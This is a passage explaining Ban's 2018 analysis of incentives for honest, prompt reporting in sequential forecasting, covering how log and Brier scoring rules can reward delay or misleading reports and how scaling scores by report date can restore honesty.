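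*Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) explains the general problem. The payments to Alice and Bob add up to the total improvement from the first forecast to the last. If Alice's final report is truthful, that total is fixed, so she earns the most by minimizing Bob's payment. She can do this by staying silent or by misleading him and correcting the error later. Ban suggests that a stock analyst who hears bad news about a company might at first understate how much it will reduce earnings.

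Whether honesty is the best strategy depends on the scoring rule and on how the forecasters' information is related. Ban studied forecasts of continuous quantities where the errors in the forecasters' information are normally distributed. Under the log score, reporting promptly and honestly is best if those errors are not too strongly correlated. Under a continuous version of the Brier score, it is never best for someone who will report again, because a large enough lie always does better.

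Paying everyone the score of the final forecast would remove the reason to mislead, but people with no information could collect the same reward by repeating others. Paying each person only their lowest score would discourage second reports, so people might never share valuable late information.

### Scaling scores by the date of the report

Ban's preferred remedy is to make later reports count less. A report *p* made at time *t*, replacing a report *p*′ made at time *t*′, earns

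$$k(t)\,S(p,y)-k(t')\,S(p',y),$$

where *k* falls over time. If second-year reports count a tenth as much as first-year ones, waiting earns Alice 0.0019 on average and an immediate honest report still earns 0.012. Honesty is then her best strategy whichever way her clue points. With normally distributed information, Ban proves that a steep enough scale restores prompt honesty under both scores unless the forecasters' information is perfectly correlated.

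Scaling the score by the report date doesn't change the best report, because the factor is already known when the forecaster reports. In the ten-year example, a report made in year two might count 90% as much as one made in year one, whatever the answer, so the best report remains 30%. Scaling by the resolution date raised it to 42% because the factor then depended on whether and when the event happened. Forecasters can choose when to report, but whichever date they choose, yes and no get the same weight.

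The two kinds of discounting can still occur together. If a forecaster is impatient and gets paid at resolution, Ban's factor does not remove the bias towards early outcomes. To remove it, the developer would also have to pay on a fixed date.

This remedy works as intended only if the scores are never positive. Suppose the developer scores forecasts as one minus the squared error, and a new report raises the score from 0.90 to 0.95 after the factor has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The payment is 0.475 − 0.90 = −0.425, so the forecaster would rather keep the improvement private. With negative Brier scores, the same improvement earns −0.025 + 0.10 = 0.075. Repeating the old forecast would have earned 0.05 of this, but Ban warns that deducting that amount would bring back the reason to misreport.

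A steep scale also leaves little reward for late information, which may be the most useful kind on a ten-year question. Ban suggests lowering the factor with each new report instead of each day, so it falls fastest when news breaks and many people update. The market could also occasionally reset the factor to restore the reward for new information, without announcing the reset in advance so that nobody can wait for it.
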